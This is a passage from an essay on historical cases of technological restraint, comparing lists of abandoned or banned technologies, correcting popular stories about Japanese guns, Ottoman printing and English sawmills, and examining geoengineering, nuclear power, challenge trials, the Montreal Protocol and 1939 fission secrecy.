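Grace's list is shorter and more selective. She included technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value and whose research or uptake seemed drastically slowed by concerns about safety or ethics. By her account, for example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also listed nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering and the development of recreational drugs. She concluded that people commonly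 slow a technology on purpose to allow time for caution, even when that caution is probably excessive.

She counted slowing as well as stopping, so a technology can be on her list while thousands of people still work in the industry. Nuclear energy is on the list, although hundreds of reactors are running. Such cases are relevant if the aim is to gain time, but slower progress offers little reassurance if a single finished system could be catastrophic.

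Grace's colleagues separated motives more carefully. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list last revised in October 2023, covers cases in which somebody seemingly had a large incentive to pursue a technology and didn't. A narrower category within the list, "resisted technological temptations", covers people who gave up the gain because of ethical concerns or because of harms that would not soon fall on themselves, such as risks to distant strangers.

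This narrower category is the closest to relinquishment and also the least complete. The group had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It listed about a dozen others as only plausible, including the genetic engineering of humans, airships, and dietary restrictions.

AI Impacts separately lists other failures to pursue a technology that seemed worthwhile, which it had not investigated either. These include the "AI winters", when funding for AI research collapsed, and the slow start to nuclear weapons research in the Second World War. They also include Excalibur, which Maas had listed among the projects that the United States dropped because of risks and treaties. The same weapon can therefore count as evidence of restraint in one list and of something else in another, depending on how the compiler interprets the motives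 of the people who cancelled it.

### How the same history supports opposite conclusions

Kelly and Maas both include Japan's supposed ban on firearms, and they could agree on every fact about it while drawing different conclusions. Kelly uses it to support his view that bans only postpone, because the ban ended, while Maas uses it to support his view that restraint is possible, because the delay lasted 250 years.

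Most of the other entries don't overlap. Teller's ten-gigaton bomb is in Maas's catalogue but could not be in Kelly's, because no authority banned it. The French restriction on cotton machinery is in Kelly's essay but wouldn't qualify for Grace's list, because its purpose was to protect household businesses. It may well be true that governments seldom ban technologies, that most of their bans end, and that many feasible technologies still go unbuilt for a long time.

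All of these totals include cases that were not relinquishments. Some of Kelly's 40 cases came from economic protectionism or religious scruples, and some of Maas's 160 came from oversights or office politics.

### Whether bans are getting shorter

Kelly plotted how long each prohibition lasted against the year it began, and reported that prohibitions had become shorter as technology accelerated. If he was right, a ban on AI that began today would be unlikely to last. But he plotted only prohibitions that had already ended, which makes recent bans look short even if bans last as long as they used to.

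Suppose that in every era a third of bans last 10 years, a third last 50 and a third last 200, and that someone draws Kelly's chart in 2006, leaving out every ban still in force.

| Ban begins | 10-year bans end | 50-year bans end | 200-year bans end | Average on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1760 | 1800 | 1950 | 87 years |
| 1900 | 1910 | 1950 | 2100 (not on chart) | 30 years |
| 1980 | 1990 | 2030 (not on chart) | 2180 (not on chart) | 10 years |

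The average duration falls from 87 years to 10, although the real average is 87 throughout. The chart includes only bans that had ended by 2006, so a ban from 1980 could appear with a duration of at most 26 years. It also omits the most successful bans, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which was still in force in 2006 after 31 years.

Short bans from long ago may also be missing from the record. A ban that lasted three centuries is likely to appear in many documents, while one that a medieval king announced and dropped within five years may have left none. If so, the old bans that historians know about lasted longer than old bans typically did, which makes the decline in ban length look even steeper.

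A fairer test would include bans that are still in force and compare the share of each era's bans that lasted at least 20 years. In the invented example, that share is two-thirds for 1750, 1900 and 1980, so the false trend disappears. Another test would use only bans that began before 1800, all of which had more than two centuries to end before Kelly drew his chart. If durations were already falling among those bans, his conclusion would have better support.

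Kelly could still be right. He expected bans to get shorter because people lose interest in a banned technology sooner when technologies go out of date faster. But his chart can't show whether bans shortened for that reason or only look shorter because it leaves out unfinished ones.

### Refusals that leave no record

Maas thinks restraint was more common than people remember, because new weapons and failed arms control treaties are memorable, while few people ever hear about a weapon that a committee decided against. His catalogue covers only publicly documented cases, and he suspects there are many others, either because the records are missing or because nobody today has reason to think the technology was ever a serious option.

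When a state gives up a strategically important technology because of its risks or cost, people later assume that the technology could never have worked, that the state realised this, and that it would otherwise have raced to build it. They can make this mistake even when the state's reasons are documented. This protects the belief that technology is inevitable from almost any counterexample, because anything that wasn't built is treated as having been impossible.

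Maas compared the problem of missing records to what researchers on extinction call the anthropic shadow. People can only look back on a past they survived, so their history may make extinction seem less likely than it was. He returned to the subject in *No True Scotland*, with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan rulers built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were hundreds of feet tall, much taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning eventually burned them down and left almost nothing, so people seldom think of them when they picture ancient buildings.

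A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose historians know of 95 per cent of the technologies that societies adopted but only 20 per cent of those they refused, and that 10 of every 100 recorded cases are refusals. The 10 recorded refusals then represent 50 real ones, and the 90 recorded adoptions represent about 95. Refusals would make up 50 of about 145 real cases, or roughly 35 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of recorded cases.

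Nobody knows the real rates, and the answer depends heavily on them. If historians know of half of all refusals, the true share in this example is about 17 per cent. Maas's argument is a good reason to think the visible record understates the share of refusals, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Technologies that might have failed anyway

The opposite worry is that many of the listed technologies were never really tempting. If a machine was too expensive, didn't work, or had a better alternative, dropping it took no restraint, so the case is no evidence that people can refuse something they want.

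Electric cars are the most disputed example. Maas wrote that they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and declined because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader found the masculinity explanation deeply implausible and proposed a simpler one, that batteries could not compete with the internal combustion engine until very recently. The reader cited a graph showing that the energy stored in a battery of a given size grew about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and asked whether anyone could show that ideas about masculinity had a comparable effect.

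Another reader replied that the two explanations can't be separated. People thought electric cars feminine partly for technical reasons, since the cars made shorter journeys and didn't need cranking by hand. If buyers had cared more about pollution, manufacturers might have invested more in batteries and improved them sooner. This is possible, but chemists later found a better battery hard to make even with far better tools, so producing one decades earlier would have taken a great deal of investment. The first reader's account of why electric cars lost is more convincing. Even if fashion did decide the matter, drivers gave nothing up by choosing the car they liked better, so the case has little bearing on whether a society could refuse a technology it wanted.

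The same doubt applies to several of the abandoned projects. Cost helped end the nuclear-powered aircraft. Communications satellites made Project Westford's needles unnecessary. The computers of the 1980s were far too weak for DARPA's thinking machines, and when better computers arrived, companies took up the idea again with enormous budgets.

Maas acknowledged that in some of his 160 cases the people in charge thought a technology unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that in others they stopped because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. By his account, restraint seemed to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". He found these encouraging because they show that things other than technical failure can stop a technology.

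The two errors can offset each other. In the example above, 10 of every 100 recorded cases were refusals. Suppose that 8 of those 10 were technologies that would have failed anyway. If historians know of 20 per cent of real refusals, the remaining 2 represent 10, and real refusals make up just under 10 per cent of all real choices, almost the same share as in the uncorrected records. Someone who corrects only for lost records will be too optimistic about restraint, or too pessimistic if they correct only for worthless technologies.

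### Three cases that historians have examined

The longest lists contain too many entries for one person to research in depth, so their compilers have to trust other people's accounts. Specialists have studied three of the best-known stories closely and found each to be quite different from the usual version. Old, colorful cases like these are probably more prone to legend than a cancelled American missile documented in a government archive. The errors in them are a reason to check any entry before relying on it, though they don't discredit the rest.

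**Firearms in Japan.** Kelly and Maas give figures that differ by 150 years for how long Japan banned guns. Most English-language accounts draw on *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese, who made excellent guns in the sixteenth century, turned away from them for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews at the time called this history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock.

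Historians of Japan reject the story that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collected their findings, most of which had appeared only in Japanese. The supposed disarmament began with an edict of 1588 by the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi. Its first article ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including firearms, but its second mentioned only swords. In practice, officials were mainly concerned with who could carry swords in public, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else.

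Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. A survey of major parts of the Kumamoto domain found that peasants had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. Perrin dated Japan's abandonment of guns from 1637, the year the Amakusa uprising began. After the uprising, a local lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

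David Howell, one of the few historians outside Japan to challenge Perrin, found that villagers treated guns as farm tools for most of the period and began to clearly treat them as weapons in the 1840s, when they feared bandits and other disorder. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, likewise describes guns as anything from tools to ceremonial objects, depending on who owned them.

Tokugawa Japan showed a kind of restraint with guns. The shogunate brought gunmaking under official control from 1607 and later required licences for many guns. Yearly output at Sakai, one of the main gunmaking centres, fell from about 2,500 guns in the 1660s to 500 or fewer around 1700. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a more advanced firing mechanism, by 1643, but it never spread. But Japan was at peace and had almost no contact with foreign armies, so its rulers had little need of better guns. This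 fits Dafoe's view that competition is what forces societies to adopt a technology.

Enomoto was more interested in explaining why people so seldom shot one another. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose members used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. The Japanese case is therefore some evidence that a government can control how people use a dangerous technology they still own, but it is not an example of giving one up. Enomoto suspects that Perrin's version appealed in the 1970s to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons and would have welcomed a precedent.

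**Printing in the Ottoman Empire.** This was Suleyman's example. According to the usual story, two sultans banned printing. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and historians turned into accepted fact in the twentieth. A 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, reproduces her conclusion that the available sources do not support a ban. She argues that European scholars expected printing to revolutionise any society and invented explanations for why the Ottomans did without it.

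*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reprints an early European report that is typical of the material. Its writer claimed that the Ottomans would not print because they thought their scriptures would cease to be scriptures in printed form, but mentioned no decree. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial has suggested that another early reference concerned a restriction on non-Muslims who wanted to print in the language of the Muslim rulers, which would be much narrower than a general ban.

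Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by about 1500. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III formally approved a press for Turkish books. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan's decree listed ten benefits of printing. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread quickly after that, but it didn't. The press's founder, İbrahim Müteferrika, kept it going with difficulty until 1742, and Ayalon dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. Lack of demand, or the interests of people who worked with manuscripts, would explain the slow spread better than the law does.

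A sultan may have issued a ban in a document that is now lost, but there is no good evidence that these rulers tried to keep printing out. The case therefore can't support Suleyman's argument that rulers who try to keep a technology out will fail. The long delay in Turkish printing was real, so the case still belongs with Maas's other delays.

**Sawmills in England.** Many people at the time wrongly believed that mechanical sawmills were banned, and Maas gives this belief as the reason England went without them for centuries. Bowett's *London's First Commercial Sawmill* (2008) cites Robert Dossie, who wrote in 1768 that nobody had built mills driven by wind or water because hand sawyers opposed them, especially in London, because many people wrongly thought them illegal, and because they were unprofitable. Dossie reasoned that merchants would import sawn timber as long as it was cheaper,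 and would import whole logs once English mills could saw them at the same price. Bowett takes this to mean that a sufficient commercial incentive would have produced sawmills despite the other obstacles.

An older tradition blames sawyers for the abandonment of England's first sawmill. *Mills and Forests*, a local history from Nova Scotia, quotes an 1863 account by Samuel Smiles, in which a Dutchman built the mill near London in 1663 and soon abandoned it because the workmen were so hostile. Sawmills were certainly at risk a century later. On 10 May 1768, rioters badly damaged the wind-powered mill that Charles Dingley had built at Limehouse in 1767, according to the catalogue entry for the London Topographical Society's *London Topographical Record Vol XXVII* (1995).

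The government responded to the riot by supporting the sawmill rather than banning it. Cooney's *Eighteenth Century British Sawmills* recounts that the owner had the mill repaired at public expense and that Parliament passed an Act against machine-breaking, prompted also by attacks on cotton-spinning machines in the north. Among the obstacles to sawmills, Cooney gives weight to both the sawyers' hostility and ordinary costs, including transport, which was cheap by water and expensive by land. Confusion about the law may have deterred some investors, but it was probably not the largest obstacle, since anyone who expected to make a fortune from a sawmill had good reason to find out what the law said.

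## Civilian technologies held back for safety or ethics

Lists of abandoned technologies seldom record how much anyone stood to gain from them, so it is hard to tell whether giving them up took much restraint. AI Impacts tried to measure the potential gains from the civilian technologies it had investigated, which people had held back because of ethical concerns or harm to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aimed to find out when such concerns can overcome a large incentive, partly to predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development.

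In March 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts published three case studies on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. His colleague Korzekwa (2023) drew some lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, but warned that he had written more confidently than he felt.

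In all three cases, the decision to hold back came mostly from people other than those who might have profited. An electricity company needs a licence to build a reactor, and a vaccine company needs an ethics board's permission to infect volunteers. The cases therefore show how a society can restrain its companies and scientists, but provide less evidence about whether companies restrain themselves.

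### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate to counteract global warming. The most widely discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts this method's direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as weaker solar power and slower crop growth might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

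No single actor could collect those trillions. Heninger thought a large country was the most likely to go ahead, and estimated its net gain at around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company might want to save its market from climate policy, but its gain would be marginal and it could face a damaging backlash.

Scientists have discussed solar geoengineering since the 1960s, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. But for decades a taboo discouraged them from publishing, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate and journal editor, broke the taboo with a paper in 2006, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year.

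Outdoor experiments were still very rare. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports guide many governments, did not recommend experiments. Funding agencies therefore seldom paid for them, and by 2023 opponents had stopped both stratospheric experiments that researchers had attempted since 2010. Governments could then decline to use the technology because nobody had shown it was safe, although Korzekwa pointed out that the opposition to research was why nobody had.

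The opponents had a reason to object even to harmless experiments. Katharine Ricke, who studies geoengineering at the University of California San Diego, said in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) that anxiety about what such experiments would lead to next was well-founded. The rush of papers after 2006 suggests that one respected person's decision can open up a field.

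Heninger found two other common objections to geoengineering less convincing as explanations for the restraint. The first is that it would tempt countries to stop cutting emissions, but he argued that they already cut less than a rational actor would. The second is that it needs an international authority that doesn't exist, but he argued that large countries often pursue their own interests where international law is unclear.

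The taboo has weakened further since his study. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* recounts that the entrepreneur Luke Iseman had already released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. According to *Prospect* magazine, he broke no law, and investors gave his company $750,000 to sell "cooling credits". A larger company, Stardust Solutions, reportedly raised $60 million for outdoor experiments. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by the campaign group behind Geoengineering Monitor, lists this among the funding for 2025, along with €62 million from ARIA, a British government research agency.

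A norm among climate scientists did little to restrain entrepreneurs who didn't need their approval. Some politicians now want to replace the norm with law. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes bills in many American states between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

Korzekwa was not surprised that no country had deployed geoengineering. It would work within months or years, and the damage from warming was not yet very great, so a government could wait until it needed the technology. So far, people have mainly held back research, and nobody knows whether they would still refuse to use geoengineering in a severe climate crisis.

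### Nuclear power

Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. Heninger's nuclear study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), reports that France got 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Italy had given them up. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2008 a new government called this a "terrible mistake", put the cost at over €50 billion and planned new reactors. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Germany also decided to close its reactors that year.

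Italy's nationwide restraint has lasted for over 35 years, but it may end soon. *Giorgia Meloni's government bets on unproven nuclear tech* (Martuscelli, 2025) reported that Italian ministers were again drawing up plans for reactors, despite both referendums. Italy fits AI Impacts' criterion imperfectly, because many Italians presumably voted against reactors out of fear for their own safety.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but between 1978 and 2013 American companies started no reactor that they later finished. Local protests ended a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964, but campaigners never won a national vote against the technology. In Heninger's account, regulators kept adding safety rules and often changed them while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times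 as much.

Heninger estimated the losses from this by assuming that better regulation would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Replacing coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would then save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save close to nothing directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Gas had already been displacing coal, however. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2022, so the larger estimate applies only if reactors replaced all the coal that was left.

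### Why American reactors became more expensive

Most technologies get cheaper as companies build more of them. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost per unit is C = a·xᵇ, where x is the total amount built so far and a and b are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2ᵇ, called the learning rate.

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) calculates these rates for seven countries, using construction costs without interest and the total capacity of all reactors started worldwide. Until that total reached about 32 gigawatts in the late 1960s, the American learning rate was 23 per cent, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 0.77. After that, the rate was −94 per cent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 1.94. The table applies both rates to a reactor that costs 100 at the turning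 point.

| World capacity started | Cost if the early rate had continued | Cost at the later rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GW | 100 | 100 |
| 64 GW | 77 | 194 |
| 128 GW | 59 | 376 |
| 256 GW | 46 | 730 |

After three doublings, the reactor costs 16 times as much as it would have at the early rate. In a note to the published version, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, Lang put the actual increase for American reactors started between 1968 and 1978 at about seven times. The cost of coal plants less than doubled over a longer period, so general increases in wages, materials and environmental requirements can't explain most of the rise in reactor costs.

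Korzekwa used Lang's data to argue that blocking the use of a technology also holds back its development. With fewer plants and small experiments, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. This can explain why costs stayed high, but not why they rose, because a country that stops building stays where it is on the learning curve. American costs rose while companies were still building many reactors, and worldwide construction starts didn't peak until 1976, several years after costs began to rise. Rising costs first discouraged construction, and the lack of construction then made it harder to bring costs down.

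Lang didn't investigate why costs had begun to rise, but he thought the likely root cause was growing concern about safety, which the anti-nuclear movement encouraged, and the political and regulatory response to it. South Korea gives this some support, because its costs fell after it began building reactors in 1972. However, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) cautioned in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that independently verified cost data from South Korea are largely missing.

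Their own study of 107 American plants found an even worse learning rate of −115 per cent, measured against American capacity alone. Costs rose even when companies repeated a standard design. In three of the four designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of one common reactor design between 1976 and 1987. A 1988 government account attributed these expenses to the spread of safety rules, constant redesign, redone work and the low morale that resulted. But for containment buildings, the heavy structures around reactors, the researchers found that safety regulation explained only part of the cost increase, and that construction workers had also become less productive.

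Korzekwa's summary attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building American reactors to safety oversight. That is slightly more than the ninefold increase Heninger gives, and it overstates the role of regulation. Regulation probably did a great deal to stop American reactor building, but poor management and falling productivity also contributed.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. A challenge trial needs far fewer people and can take as little as two months, because researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger traced today's caution about challenge trials to a series of abuses, including a study from 1954 to 1971 in which researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children. Congress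 responded in 1974 with a law that created institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical.

Review boards have approved challenge trials for malaria, cholera and many other diseases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in one. Britain didn't take a step towards a COVID-19 challenge trial until 17 February 2021 (Burrell, *First, Do Harm*), when several vaccines were already in use.

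Heninger estimated that challenge trials could have produced vaccines two months sooner. He assumed researchers would have finished preparing by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began final trials that took four months. But he also wrote that preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. If researchers had started preparing when scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and taken eight months, a two-month trial would have ended in November, at the same time as the ordinary trials. To save two months, they would have had to prepare faster than Heninger's best case or have done much of the work beforehand.

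His estimate of lives lost is also uncertain. He estimated that a two-month delay led to about 100,000 deaths by spreading the pandemic's American death toll evenly over 25 months. When he instead compared deaths before and after vaccines became available, he got 20,000. He considered both figures underestimates. A separate study, cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, put the time saved at one to eight months and the benefit at 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

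Some critics thought challenge trials were unnecessary. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020), an opinion piece from June, observed that doctors were confirming close to 100,000 new cases a day, which should be enough for an ordinary trial. Pfizer's and Moderna's quick results support this. Challenge trials would save more time with a rarer disease, since researchers running an ordinary trial might wait years for enough volunteers to catch it.

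### How the restraint worked

Korzekwa thought social norms strongly influenced all three cases, especially when enforceable rules backed them. He expected that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company, which is a much greater threat than a fine. However, norms vary from place to place, as France and Italy show, and governments will break them if they expect to keep the breach secret.

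Scientists are especially influential while a technology is new, because politicians and the public defer to what they take to be the scientific view. A scientific community is also small enough for a few prestigious members to sway it, which makes restraint easier to both start and undo. Climate scientists discouraged geoengineering research around the world without a treaty, and one of their most eminent colleagues ended the taboo on publishing about it with a single paper.

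Regulators have a different incentive to hold technologies back, because people blame them for the harm they allow but seldom credit them for the good. Suppose a review board considers a trial that has a 99 per cent chance of saving a thousand lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing a volunteer. If the trial succeeds, the researchers become famous, but if the volunteer dies, the board faces a scandal. If the board refuses, hardly anyone notices. A board that cared only about its reputation would refuse, even if the trial could save a million lives.

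A board can withstand an incentive worth billions of dollars because its members won't share in the benefit or be thanked for it. In the United States, researchers can't appeal a board's decision, and the board doesn't have to justify it. But boards must care about more than reputation, since researchers around the world ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Korzekwa didn't know whether anyone had designed the system to work this way.

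Disasters also helped opponents. People who argue against nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and people who argue against challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa couldn't tell how much such events had changed people's minds and how much they had given existing opponents a memorable example.

### Whether anyone was really tempted

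The three accounts of the project differ in how much value they say people gave up.

| Case | AI Impacts' list | Heninger's case study | Korzekwa's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide, about $10 billion for a large country | $1–10 trillion a year |
| Nuclear power, per country | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Up to tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year |
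| COVID-19 challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives | Billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives |

The geoengineering figures have a more serious problem than rounding. AI Impacts set out to find cases in which an actor gave up a large gain of its own, but for geoengineering it lists the benefit to the whole world, which is 100 to 1,000 times what Heninger thought a large country would gain.

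Korzekwa considered this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He couldn't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it was unclear who could have captured the value. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, and no company could have charged them for it.

Heninger thought Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more profit by finishing their vaccine trials two months earlier. Korzekwa doubted it, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly, so the companies might only have made the same sales sooner. The American government had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, which secured many of those sales whenever the vaccines were ready. A company that finished two months before its rival might have won some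 of the rival's customers, but faster trials would probably have helped both companies.

Nuclear power is the clearest case of a technology that companies wanted, since American electricity companies had ordered reactors in large numbers at the prices of the 1960s. American nuclear power is therefore the best evidence in the project that a society can hold back something companies want, although regulation was only part of what held it back.

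### When restraint does harm

Some of this restraint probably killed more people than it saved. Lang estimated that continuing to add 30 gigawatts of nuclear capacity a year after 1985, in place of coal, would have prevented 4.2 million deaths by 2015. He assumed that coal kills 60 people per terawatt-hour of electricity. With the figure of 25 that Heninger used, the total is about 1.7 million. The estimate also assumes that countries would have wanted all those reactors, but even a small fraction of those deaths would far exceed the known deaths from nuclear accidents.

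Korzekwa was impressed by how well regulators could resist pressure, but thought public support for the present nuclear safety rules was "gravely mistaken". The blame asymmetry makes such mistakes likely, because it encourages regulators to refuse beneficial projects as well as dangerous ones.

The case that holding back the technology did net harm is weaker for the other two technologies. Rules on medical experiments prevent abuses and help people trust vaccines, and Heninger's figures don't count either benefit. He also judged the risks of geoengineering to be much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. He may be right, but researchers have not done the outdoor experiments that would test his judgment.

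AI Impacts also looked for cases where people gave up something valuable, so its examples are likely to make restraint look like a loss. A refusal that prevented a disaster would be harder to recognise, because the disaster never happened. The three cases are some evidence that societies can hold back a useful technology, but we can't learn much from them about how often doing so is wise.

### The Montreal Protocol

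Governments had much more success with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not investigated them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and a few other countries stopped most uses of CFCs in aerosols over the next few years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Two years later, while researchers were still establishing the cause, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut their use of the main CFCs by half. As the evidence strengthened, they agreed to stop production almost entirely, by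 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had opposed regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The companies could sell substitutes to many of the same customers, and people could keep their refrigerators. Many of these substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

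The treaty also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and later stopped importing products containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out to profit from everyone else's restraint would lose customers and suppliers. Rich members paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch to other chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

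Scientists could measure the air to check whether the CFC ban was working and to detect cheating. Levels of the main CFCs are falling, and researchers expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

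None of AI Impacts' three cases involved trade measures of this kind. Italy gave up reactors while France kept them, and Italy could still buy French electricity. The three cases also had no treaty that paid reluctant countries to join.

All three technologies had alternatives, but the alternatives were worse in important ways. Countries without reactors often burned coal or gas, which kill far more people per unit of electricity. Cutting emissions addresses the cause of global warming but costs much more than geoengineering. Ordinary vaccine trials worked well for COVID-19 but are slower for rarer diseases.

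These differences mattered more than the number of producers. Only a few companies were close to a COVID-19 vaccine, and reactors are too large to build in secret. Geoengineering is harder to contain because even a tiny company can release a little sulphur dioxide, although cooling the planet would take far more money.

Scientists also did not agree about the harm. The evidence against CFCs grew stronger after governments began to act, whereas the evidence suggests that nuclear power is a less deadly source of electricity than coal. The dispute about challenge trials is mostly about ethics, so more data would not settle it. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, but without outdoor experiments they couldn't measure the danger they feared or show that holding back had prevented it.

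## Halts called by scientists themselves

The officials and review boards who held back reactors and challenge trials had little to gain from either. Scientists who stop their own research give up discoveries they want to make, and they have seldom agreed to do it. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for private efforts to control a technology's dangers with little help from government, and found only six that seemed similar enough to AI development to be worth studying. Loke judged the most successful to be the secrecy that nuclear physicists adopted in 1939–40 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Katja Grace wrote case studies of both, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, published in 2015.

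### Secrecy about nuclear fission

In a nuclear chain reaction, a splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split other nuclei. Leo Szilard had worried since the mid-1930s that such a reaction could power a bomb. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history that draws on the physicists' letters and recollections, reports that both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

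Under Szilard's plan, physicists would continue their experiments and send papers to journals as usual, so that the date would prove who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Szilard wanted to keep the results from Germany, and later that year he helped prepare Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb. Because the research would have continued, the episode is a test of whether competing scientists can agree to give up something they value, in this case public credit for an important result, rather than an example of relinquishment.

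By early April, Fermi had reluctantly agreed to go along with his colleagues. Leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a group in Washington had also promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement, seemingly proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If the French kept quiet while others published, they might lose funding for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They had also learned of an American news report that made it seem the Washington group had already announced the main finding.

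On 22 April 1939, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research began.

This first attempt lasted only a few weeks. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's findings, describes Joliot's refusal as largely ending the campaign, but Weart's account shows that the more effective secrecy came afterwards. Once war began in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. In the still-neutral United States, the government left the matter to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded several others to withhold theirs.

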